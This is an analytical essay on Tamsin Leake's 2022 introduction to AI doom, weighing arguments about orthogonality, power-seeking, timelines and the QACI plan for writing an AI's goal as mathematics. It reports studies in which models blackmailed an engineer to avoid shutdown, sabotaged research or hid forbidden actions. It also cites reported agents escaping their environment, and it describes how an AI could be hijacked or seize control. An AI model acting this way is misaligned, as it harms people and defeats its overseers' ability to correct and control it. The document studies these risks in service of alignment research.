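# Tamsin Leake's "a casual intro to AI doom and alignment"

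## The post, its author and the ideas it assumes

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue goals that lead to worlds people would want. Much of the field starts from the worry that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might pursue something nobody wanted and be too capable for anyone to stop. In *a casual intro to AI doom and alignment*, a short essay in lower-case letters, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake explained this worry to people outside the field and asked them to help. Leake published it in November 2022 on a personal website, carado.moe, and on two forums: LessWrong, where alignment researchers hold much of their public discussion, and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month.

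The post's three headings are questions about what is going on, what AI alignment is, and how the reader can help. Under the first, Leake writes that organizations such as OpenAI and DeepMind are building ever more advanced AI, mostly because they find it exciting and expect it to improve the world, and argues that the likely result is "doom". This means the loss of everything people value, typically through extinction, or something worse. Leake then defines alignment, estimates that between 70 and 300 people work on it, admits that they largely don't know what they are doing, and warns that one safe AI would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Under the last heading, Leake advises readers to look after themselves, learn about alignment and, if possible, do research, which Leake regards as the bottleneck. The post ends with the hope that AI could create a utopia.

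Leake's opening summary says that doom is likely and will probably come this decade or perhaps the next. Leake doesn't claim to be certain, only confident enough to make these issues the thing to work on. In a comment elsewhere, Leake complained that people hear "probably within ten years" as "in about ten years", and suggested thinking of a half-life instead. If half of all possible worlds meet their doom within ten years, and the danger is the same every year, about 7 percent of them do so in the first year. Someone who believes this has a reason to start work at once instead of studying for five years first.

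Leake must have edited the EA Forum copy at least once after November 2022, because its reading list includes an invitation to a chat server for "my alignment research organization, Orthogonal", which Leake announced only in 2023. Little else in the copy looks later than 2022. It mentions GitHub Copilot but not ChatGPT, and the only AI developers it names are OpenAI, DeepMind and, in a quotation, Facebook AI Research. The argument for doom is word for word the same in both forum copies, and it is fair to read it as Leake's position in late 2022.

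### From Copilot to Orthogonal

The arguments about AI risk had little effect on Leake at first. Leake writes that the worry became emotional only "when github copilot and things like it came out", and Leake then changed direction. Copilot is a programming assistant that suggests code as the programmer types.

By August 2022 Leake had joined Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers at the company Conjecture. The first cohort ran from August to October, initially in France and then in Conjecture's London offices, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. The five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Two already knew the field deeply, two had thought about it a lot on their own and one was fairly new to it, though Conjecture did not say who was who. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains the reasoning behind the programme.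 Newcomers found the theoretical side of alignment hard to enter, and the mentors they did find tended to steer them into a few existing lines of research. Conjecture wanted a larger and more varied set of approaches.

Leake's post describes the same field less hopefully, as one where people pursue varied investigations, mostly without an overall plan, and do not agree on what would be necessary or sufficient to solve the problem. Leake listed this variety among the signs of confusion, while Conjecture wanted more of it. The two judgements are compatible, since a field with no agreed plan may well need more candidates for one. They were also made at around the same time. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, dated 24 November 2022, Conjecture reported that the first cohort had finished a few weeks earlier.

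During Refine, Leake also wrote a longer and more technical companion piece, *my current outlook on AI risk mitigation* (2022), which the casual post links to for Leake's view of how to prevent doom. In the companion, Leake takes the danger for granted and argues only about what to do. It also includes several premises that the casual post leaves out.

The following year Leake announced Orthogonal, a European non-profit for alignment research where several researchers intended to work full-time. Leake appears as the founder in the announcement and as "co-founder and head of research" in a later forum profile. Leake placed Orthogonal's work in the agent foundations tradition and wrote that the organization "largely" shared the model of AI risk of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group with the most experience in that tradition. The 2022 post has a similar outlook to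 MIRI's, and readers unfamiliar with MIRI will find it hard to tell where the post's pessimism comes from.

### Agent foundations and "AGI Ruin"

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, agents and optimization are. Its researchers want results that hold for any AI design, including those not yet invented. In most alignment work, researchers instead train, test or look inside existing neural networks. Agent foundations researchers want this generality because a superintelligence may differ greatly from current systems. Lessons from those systems might then not apply to it, but a theorem about agents in general would.

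In a LessWrong comment, Leake discussed one of these questions, which is how to assign probabilities to infinitely many copies of yourself. If a computer program grows forever and contains a copy of you at infinitely many places, you need to know how likely you are to be each copy to predict what you will see next. The copies can't all be equally likely, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. Leake preferred to number the places and weight the nth by 1/n². These weights add up to π²/6, and dividing each by that total gives the first place a probability of about 61 percent and the second about 15 percent. The rival proposal, which Leake found less natural, was to give more weight to places whose numbers can be output by shorter programs. A human can go through life without settling this, but an AI that reasons about copies or simulations of itself would need some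 answer, and its actions might depend on which one it used.

MIRI did more than any other organization to start this line of research, and by 2022 its co-founder and best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the most pessimistic people in the field. That June he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, would kill everyone. He writes in the introduction that he had tried and failed several times to produce a well-organized account, and that he was publishing a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because he thought it marginally better than publishing nothing.

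Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would be satisfied with an AGI that could carry out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, even if its goals didn't perfectly match human values. He also thinks the problem can be solved in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares alignment to the history of neural networks. For decades researchers built them with the sigmoid, a fragile function that transmits training signals badly through many layers. Later they found that max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, works much better. He thinks alignment researchers are still at the sigmoid stage and will have to face the real test with the methods they have.

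The list proper opens with the claim that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. Yudkowsky's evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that overtook all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He then argues that alignment must work on the "first critical try", because researchers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but a mistake with a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. He also argues that time is limited, because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He adds that developers can train an AI safely only while it is too weak to do great harm, so any good behaviour they instil has to persist when the AI reaches a level of ability at which nobody could have tested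 it.

Leake draws on this document twice. To support the warning that one safe AI is not enough, Leake borrows Yudkowsky's refrain about stopping "Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". Leake also quotes the passage on the low bar to tell readers who ask whose values an AI should have that the situation is too desperate to be picky. The two pieces differ in tone. Yudkowsky writes that humanity is not on course to solve the problem and spends much of the list rebuking people who think otherwise. Leake calls doom "likely" but does not scold, and tells newcomers not to become "too doomer".

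The post was also one of several attempts that month to help beginners. The index of LessWrong (2022) for the first four days of November lists a newcomer's guide to technical AI safety by a user called zeshen, probably Chin Ze Shen of the same Refine cohort, and a thread by Robert Miles for basic questions, which drew 105 comments. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky tells readers who do not already know what "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence" are, and why they are true, that they need a different introduction. Leake wrote one, but it also uses both terms without explaining them.

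### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. According to the thesis, nothing forces such an AI to care about human morality, even if it understands it perfectly well, and it could use that knowledge to get more paperclips. This conflicts with people's tendency to feel that a very intelligent being would notice how pointless the goal is. Leake goes further and argues that even if objective values exist, a superhuman optimizer can ignore them and maximize paperclips.

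A textbook model of a decision-maker shows where the idea comes from. Let A be the set of actions open to an agent, and let U be a function that gives each action a score according to how well its results serve the goal. The agent picks

a* = argmax U(a), over all a in A,

which means the action with the highest score. Intelligence, in this model, is skill at finding that action. The goal enters only through U, and the same skill at searching would serve a U that counts paperclips or a U that measures human happiness. The thesis concerns which minds are possible. It does not by itself tell anyone which minds AI companies will build, and Leake needs a further premise for that, namely that nobody knows how to choose the goal of an advanced AI.

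Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for an early version of it, and Bostrom later gave it the name. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off on the way, because then no coffee would arrive. It has this reason although nobody gave it a wish to live, and a robot whose only goal was to post letters would have the same reason. More energy and computing power also help with nearly any large task. Leake's post applies this to an AI with the wrong goal. Everything people value consists of matter and energy, and the AI could put both to other uses.

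Yudkowsky mentions people who told him to stop "fighting old wars" over these two ideas because his side had won them. People were still debating the ideas five months later. Between 7 and 11 November, the index of LessWrong (2022) lists a post proposing a caveat to the orthogonality thesis, another titled "Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible", and a user's question about whether anyone had built a working demonstration of the coffee example.

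Leake calls two agents aligned when they rank possible worlds in the same order, which is different from wanting the same thing for themselves. If all Leake wants is to ride a rollercoaster, an AI aligned with Leake wants Leake to ride it and doesn't want to ride it itself. Safety in the narrow sense of not ending the world is a much weaker property than alignment. Leake jokes that "delete it" is a simple technique that guarantees this kind of safety for any AI.

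In the companion piece, *my current outlook on AI risk mitigation*, Leake relies on two further terms that are missing from the casual post. Recursive self-improvement is an AI improving its own design, with each version better at making the next. A singleton is an agent powerful enough that nobody can stop it from getting what it pursues. In the scenario Leake considers most likely, an AI improves itself until it is a singleton, and its goals then determine the whole future. Leake says in the casual post that an AI with the wrong goal would want everything, but doesn't explain there how it would become able to take it.

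## The argument that doom is the default outcome

Leake's case for doom takes up only a few sentences of the post. Set out in order, it runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows how to make an advanced AI pursue any specific goal, let alone a goal that covers everything people care about.
2. Because of this and the orthogonality thesis, the first AI that is good at pursuing something will very probably pursue something people don't want.
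3. By instrumental convergence, that AI will want to use as many resources as possible, including everything people value.
4. Powerful AI will probably arrive within this decade or the next.

An AI that wants all these resources must also be able to take them, so the argument depends on the companion piece's scenario, in which an AI improves itself into a singleton. Nobody could correct such an AI's goals afterwards, so developers would have one chance to get them right. Leake thinks a lasting balance between several powerful AIs is unlikely, because every gain in ability along the way gives some system another opportunity to start improving itself.

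The argument also relies on the companion piece's claim that good values are a very narrow target. If that claim were false, an AI with a more or less arbitrary goal might still produce a world people could live with.

Both pieces assume that the AI will have a goal. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks why a machine couldn't play chess, direct air traffic and manage your finances without wanting anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers that intelligence may not require goals, but companies will probably choose to build systems that carry out plans on their own, because such systems can replace human labour.

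### From possible goals to probable goals

The orthogonality thesis covers only which minds are possible, not which are likely, so Leake's claim that an AI's goal is "very unlikely to be something we want" has to rest on developers being unable to choose that goal or on how few goals we would want an AI to have. Gallow argues that an AI trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to perform that task than to want any one of the countless other things a mind could want.

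The narrow-target argument is a counting argument. In the general form given in the post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In the argument about AI, the space is all possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival.

Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize this way of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond directly to an argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other ends later. According to the argument, possible schemers outnumber possible non-schemers because very many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an honest AI needs a fairly specific goal.

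Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a case with a known answer. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has more than 430 million digits. The network was trained on 992 pairs. The number of assignments that get all 992 right also has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of those assignments get even half of the other pairs right. Based on this count, one would expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on new ones. In practice such networks generalize. Networks that fail do exist close by, and other researchers found some by rewarding bad performance on new data, but ordinary training does not find them.

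Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility deserves equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a probability of 50 percent. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

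Several readers replied that we should count settings of the network's internal parameters, because many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. By that count, the addition network should generalize, and it does. But a simple goal can still be a bad one, so this doesn't remove the worry about AI. Another reader argued that a capable planner with almost any goal would give the right answers in training because that would help it reach the goal later, and that an addition network can't plan like this.

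A third reader was less impressed, and cited an experiment with a video game. An AI that had always found a coin at the right-hand edge of the level learned to run right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of training rounds, the AI learned to go for the coin, as intended, even though many strange rules would also have fitted those rounds.

This exchange leaves the counting argument much weaker than it looks on its own. Once the possibilities have different weights, the weights largely determine the conclusion, and they depend on what training favours. Belrose and Pope's 0.1 percent estimate has no firmer basis, though, because refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is rare.

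A reader of Leake's companion piece suggested that an AI could avoid the narrow target, and wouldn't need to learn human values, if it aimed at human empowerment, meaning people's ability to fulfil whatever long-term goals they have. Even people who disagree about nearly everything else could use more of it. Another reader answered that human empowerment is a really narrow target too. That seems right, because someone would still have to specify who counts as human and what counts as a real choice, and then make the AI pursue exactly that. Empowerment may be an easier goal to write down than the whole of human values, but the first step of Leake's argument still applies.

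### Would the AI want everything?

Leake infers that an AI that ends up with an unwanted goal will go after as many resources as it can. Gallow distinguishes the claim that having resources would help the AI from the claim that seeking them would be rational for it. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to take the atoms in your body.

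To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with random desires. Let D(W) be how much the AI wants a possible world W, and let P(W|A) be the probability of that world if the AI does A. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P(W|A), summed over all worlds.

Gallow draws the values of D at random, without favouring any world, and asks which acts come out best. Of any two acts, each is equally likely to be better. With three or more, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to come out best. If the values of D follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of A has a standard deviation of σ · √(Σ P(W|A)²). The square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act that leads to four worlds with equal probability. The certain act's expected utility varies more, so it is more often the highest, and also more often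 the lowest.

Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards keeping choices open. Suppose an AI is offered five prizes, one per day, and taking a prize ends the game. The first prize has a one in five chance of being the AI's favourite, so the AI waits with a probability of four in five. The bias towards keeping choices open differs from a survival instinct, because it would favour playing Russian roulette if surviving each round brought another choice and declining to play ended the game. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

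Tarsney's result supports Leake more. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes and their probabilities, and proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer the position with more power when one clearly offers more than the other. Often, though, neither position clearly offers more. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and get one of the other three at random. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally is certain to avoid the one it hates with the first option, and has a 5/6 chance of avoiding it with the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. Which option gives more power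 therefore depends on the agent's goals.

This difficulty largely disappears when absolute power is within reach. Whatever an agent wants, it can do no better than being able to bring about any outcome at will, and Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an AI will do. Leake's third step therefore depends heavily on the singleton premise. It also depends on the AI having an open-ended goal, such as making paperclips, where more matter always helps, rather than a limited one, such as getting a quart of milk.

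Even an AI that wants power may not want it enough to wipe people out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an AI to a state, which can seek power without obliterating its rivals, partly because the state may care at least a little about the people who live in them. An AI that gave human welfare no weight would lack this restraint, so the objection depends on what goals training produces.

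Philosophers also dispute goal preservation, the tendency on Bostrom's list that Gallow considers most plausible. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. One reply is that developers will probably build goal-preserving AIs anyway, because humans roughly preserve their own goals and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

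### How far developers can steer current models

All of these disputes are ultimately about Leake's first step, and the evidence on that step has changed since 2022. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at the AI company Anthropic. They placed the company's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases, averaged over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

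The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which an AI declined to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1 percent. The researchers then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These worked as well as the larger set with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

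In another experiment they used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. These cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

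These results count against the literal claim that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI pursue anything specific. Developers can shift a model's general dispositions in ways that can carry over to situations that look nothing like the training data. But their control is far from complete. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the tests improved test scores without improving results on separate audits, so a developer could mistake a narrow fix for a general one. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character rather than to the model as a whole.

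Other work from 2026 is similarly mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents devised training methods that significantly reduced ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each problem already had a benchmark. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

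In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models, Lindsey adds, can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor.

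None of these experiments tests the kind of AI that Leake has in mind. The fall from 22 to 3 percent is in how often a model misbehaved in situations its developers invented, and Kutasov and colleagues note that blackmail by a model of that ability would not be catastrophic. A superintelligence with goals its developers didn't intend would have good reason to pass the same tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Still, these results should have surprised an alignment researcher who expected no training to generalize at all, and that researcher should now be somewhat less sure of Leake's first step.

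### The timing

Leake's window of this decade or the next runs to the end of the 2030s, and recent forecasts fall near its beginning. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues from the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

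Their main evidence was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. This also bears on recursive self-improvement, which a reader of the companion piece had questioned in 2022. The reader objected that AI systems were nowhere near understanding how they themselves worked and were, if anything, getting further from it. By late 2026, AI systems were speeding up the research that produces their successors, though humans still took part.

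The best reason for caution about the new dates is the forecasters' own record. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, they inferred from METR's report a speed-up that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance. They published the November update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. One of that update's simpler methods, which extrapolates what AI company staff say about their own productivity, points to mid-2028 instead of 2027.

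Leake's claim about timing would still hold if there were a delay of a few years, but not if the delay were several decades. Even then, the rest of the argument would hold, and people would have more time to respond.

### Putting numbers on the steps

An argument with several steps can feel stronger than it is. To illustrate with figures that are not Leake's, suppose doom requires five things: developers fail to choose the AI's goal, the goal it gets is bad for people, it seeks overwhelming power, it succeeds, and all this happens before 2040. If the five are independent and each is 90 percent likely, the probability of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. At 70 percent each, it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so someone can find every step likely and still think doom unlikely.

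Splitting an argument into steps like this can also make its conclusion look less likely than it is, a mistake some writers on AI risk call the multiple-stage fallacy. The steps are not really independent. If developers can't choose an AI's goal, a bad goal becomes much more likely, and an AI able to become a singleton is also the kind most likely to try. If the first step has a probability of 70 percent, and each of the four later steps has a probability of 95 percent given the earlier ones, the total is 0.7 × 0.95⁴, or about 57 percent instead of 17 percent.

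A list of steps also leaves out other routes to doom. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises to argue for an existential catastrophe by 2070, but covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AIs. Leake's companion piece mentions a much less capable AI that makes a plague because somebody let it print any molecules. Each such route adds to the total probability of doom. But a reader who gives only a 30 percent chance to the first step of the route that Leake considers most likely can't give that route more than 30 percent overall, however likely the later steps are.

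## Why one safe AI would not be enough, and what Leake proposes

Leake argues that even if researchers learned how to choose an AI's goal, people would still be in danger, because one developer's success would not stop another from building a dangerous AI later. Leake says the other developer might not know about the safe method, might not care, or might not bother to use it. They might also make a mistake with it, or build a kind of AI for which it doesn't work.

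Leake borrows a diagram from alignment researcher Steven Byrnes in which a red box stands for finding a way to make AI safe and blue boxes stand for getting everyone to use it. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his line about Facebook AI Research destroying the world six months later.

The risk grows with the number of developers able to build a catastrophic AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 99 percent chance of never building one, independently of the others. With ten developers, the chance that none of them ever does is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. With a hundred, it is about 37 percent. Leake expects the number of developers to grow, assuming in the companion piece that destroying the world takes fewer resources as technology improves.

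The post suggests either making sure that everyone uses the safe method correctly or building a powerful, aligned AI that "saves us forever". It doesn't discuss a more modest defence, in which careful developers use weaker safe AIs to protect everyone else, for example by fixing the security holes a dangerous AI would exploit. Leake agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop all the other developers. That is plausible if a latecomer's AI can suddenly improve itself past every rival. If progress is gradual, the latecomer's AI would face many stronger systems working for people, and a single lapse would matter less. The warning about careless latecomers therefore depends on the same singleton scenario as the argument for doom.

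Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, one of the leading developers, escaped their intended environment in August 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. If such agents appeared, persuading every developer to use a safe method would no longer be enough, because some AIs would have no developer in charge of them.

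### Three routes, and why Leake prefers the hardest-looking one

Leake's companion piece describes three ways to deal with this. One is to build a fully aligned singleton, an AI so robustly aligned that it would reliably bring about a good world even with power that nobody could check. Such an AI would stop the dangerous projects, and Leake expects it to take care of every other risk too. But its builders would have a harder task than those building a dangerous AI, and would have to finish first.

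In the next route, which Leake calls "sponge coordination", everyone who works on AI would agree, or be forced by regulators, to build only systems as weak and safe as a sponge. Leake thinks stopping AI development altogether would be even better, but companies may more readily accept limits that leave them some profit. Leake regards sponge coordination as temporary at best, because more and more developers would have to take part and people would eventually want a benevolent superintelligence, for instance in case they met a hostile alien one.

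The remaining route is a pivotal act, which Leake uses to mean another intervention that greatly improves humanity's chances. A common example is having an AI destroy the specialized chips that other developers need. Leake says many people consider such plans toxic, with some reason, because it is very hard to tell whether one would help. AI companies were at least talking to alignment researchers in 2022, and might stop if they came to see the researchers as saboteurs.

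Leake prefers the singleton because the other two routes "seem overall harder", but admits to being "thoroughly unqualified" to talk about coordination and politics. This admission weakens the comparison a lot, because Leake's reason for rejecting sponge coordination is that so many developers would be too hard to convince and coordinate.

One reader replied that the routes would probably have to be combined. In the reader's scenario, policy work first keeps AI systems weak. Then one well-meaning lab uses an AI that accepts correction to carry out a pivotal act, which leaves time to build the fully aligned singleton properly. Leake could accept most of this, since Leake had called the other routes temporary. They disagree mainly about where people should put their effort now, and the reader thought it rather unlikely that the first capable AGI would be fully aligned.

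Another reader criticized the research strategy. Leake had written that if aligning current machine learning systems would take 50 years, and aligning a different kind of system could take as little as five, researchers should work on the different kind. The reader answered that people had pursued the formal approach for over 20 years with very little sign of progress, that its main founder seemed to have given up, and that deep learning had succeeded in that time. Leake's figures were hypothetical, so they are no reason to expect the formal approach to be faster. In Leake's defence, few people worked on it in those 20 years, and deep learning's successes were mostly in making AI more capable, not in aligning it. But the training results from 2026 support the reader's view, because they show at least partial control over the kind of system that companies build.

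### Aligned to whose values?

An AI that determines the whole future must be aligned to somebody's values. Leake says that researchers shouldn't want to align AI to everyone, and that the situation is too desperate to be picky anyway. To support the second point, Leake quotes Yudkowsky's low bar for success.

That bar suits an AI with a limited job. Its values matter little as long as it doesn't kill people, because once it does the job and stops, they can still argue about everything else. But Leake wants to build a singleton, whose values nobody could correct afterwards, so the quotation supports a different kind of AI. Desperation could still justify accepting a second-best answer, since a future run on one decent person's values is better than extinction, but it doesn't justify leaving the question open. Leake's companion piece warns that botched alignment could lead to something worse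 than death, which gives the builders of a singleton a strong reason to be careful about its goal.

Leake gives a fuller answer in later forum comments, drawing on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Leake argues that CEV for one person or a small group is enough, provided that they want everybody's values to be satisfied. It would then only be necessary to find "someone smart and reasonable" whose values would stay intact, and Leake thinks a few people at MIRI would plausibly qualify. Leake answers the worry that power corrupts idealists by saying that such a person could use the process itself to recover their original values. Leake also thinks a dictator should get some of what he wants, but less than he could get by ruling a country ruthlessly.

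One person's values needn't be selfish, since a person can want good things for everyone. But someone has to choose the person, and the billions of people affected would have no way to check or reverse the choice. Using one person's values could also make the race worse, because a government that learned that a small group was about to settle the future according to its members' wishes would have a good reason to get there first, however kind those wishes were.

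### Writing the goal as mathematics

Leake uses the name "formal-goal alignment" for the research programme behind the singleton. Orthogonal divides the work into writing a goal that would lead to good worlds if pursued, and designing an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. As in the textbook model, the AI picks the action a with the highest score U(a), and the researchers must write U entirely in mathematics. Leake distrusts goals written in ordinary language because an AI's concepts change as it learns. If U referred to "human flourishing", a superintelligence might adopt whichever interpretation was easiest to satisfy, whereas a formal definition should keep its meaning as the AI learns.

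A reader of the programme objected that moral judgement relies on fuzzy pattern recognition and can't be compressed into a formula. Leake's main proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), avoids this difficulty. Its formula points to a person instead of describing human values, and defines the goal through what that person would have answered to a different question. The procedure has five steps.

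1. Before anyone starts the AI, a computer generates a file of random data about a gigabyte long. Leake calls this file the question.
2. A trusted person at that computer reads the file. If it turns out to contain something meaningful, the person has about a week to write an answer.
3. The AI's goal includes a mathematical recipe for finding this file in the physical world and working out what would have happened if it had held other text, such as a request for a good way to score actions.
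4. In this imagined week, the person answers with a piece of mathematics. It can be a finished scoring function, or an expression that runs the week again with the person's notes as the new question.
5. The AI uses the final scoring function as U and picks the action that it expects to score highest.

The week ends before the AI exists, so the AI can't manipulate the person into giving a convenient answer. Repeating the week gives the person as much time to think as they need, although each imagined week starts with a fresh copy who knows about earlier weeks only from the notes. A copy might go mad or step in front of a truck. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake therefore lets the person set up many copies in parallel, so that later copies can ignore garbled answers.

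The random file serves as an address. To find it, the formula considers every program f that extracts the file q from a complete description w of the state of the world, and adds up their weights:

weight of q in w = Σ K(f), over all f with f(w) = q.

K gives more weight to simpler programs. A program could contain the whole file and so appear to find it in any world, but it would have to be about eight billion bits long, so K gives it almost no weight. A program that locates the file on a particular computer's disk can be far shorter. For each program, the formula also needs a second one that rebuilds the world with a different file in the same place.

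No computer could carry out this calculation exactly, since it covers the whole history of the universe. Leake replies that the AI only has to make good guesses, as people do when they guess what a colleague is thinking without first simulating the Big Bang. The AI would remain unsure which world it is in and what the person would have said, so it averages over its hypotheses h:

a* = argmax Σ P(h) · U(h, a).

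Leake stresses that the AI must average over its hypotheses about the person before it chooses, rather than simply adopt its best guess. For example, it might give two hypotheses probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. A drastic action scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while a moderate one scores 0.9 on both. An AI that trusted its best guess would take the drastic action. An AI that averages is more careful and would take the moderate one, which averages 0.9 against 0.6 for the drastic one. One reader, who was mostly convinced after long talks with Leake that the scheme could work, worried that such an AI might be so cautious that it never did anything.

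In the simplest version, the AI acts only once. It might, for example, return a single command for a computer to run, and then halt. Leake expects this command to build and launch a better AI, so the builders would have no chance to watch the system work and adjust it.

### What QACI leaves unsolved

The address may lead to the wrong place. Leake's technical note *QACI* separates accidental errors, which produce garbled answers, from errors that an adversary causes. Another AI, or a distant alien one, could fill its part of the universe with fake questions and answers that are easier to find than the real ones, and so take over the goal. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by favouring answers that come soon after the question and by attaching a signature to each real answer. The signature must be easy for people to compute but impossible for the AI, which is a demanding requirement when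 the AI is a superintelligence. For example, computing it might require a quantum computer when the AI has only ordinary ones.

Leake lists among the open problems that someone in one of the imagined weeks might launch a hostile superintelligence, which could then write the answer. The forum user Adele Lopez raised a related question about what would stop an expensive computation that the person called for from turning into an optimizer that tries to break out. Leake, in *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, answered that the person could avoid such computations until they had proofs that the computations were safe. Lopez replied that this seemed like "a big part of what having 'solved alignment' would mean". The objection is a good one, because QACI gives a careful person more time to solve alignment but still relies on that person solving it.

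The published work does not include the other half of the programme, an AI that reliably pursues whatever formal goal it is given. Leake considers research on it too dangerous to publish, because the same design would work with a bad goal, and asks people with ideas to get in touch privately. The AI would also need strict confinement, because it would optimise only the score of its output and, if it could, would take over the world to get more computing power for calculating that output. A reader complained that an AI under so many constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to be useful, and that a safer plan would start with a weak system and increase its abilities gradually.

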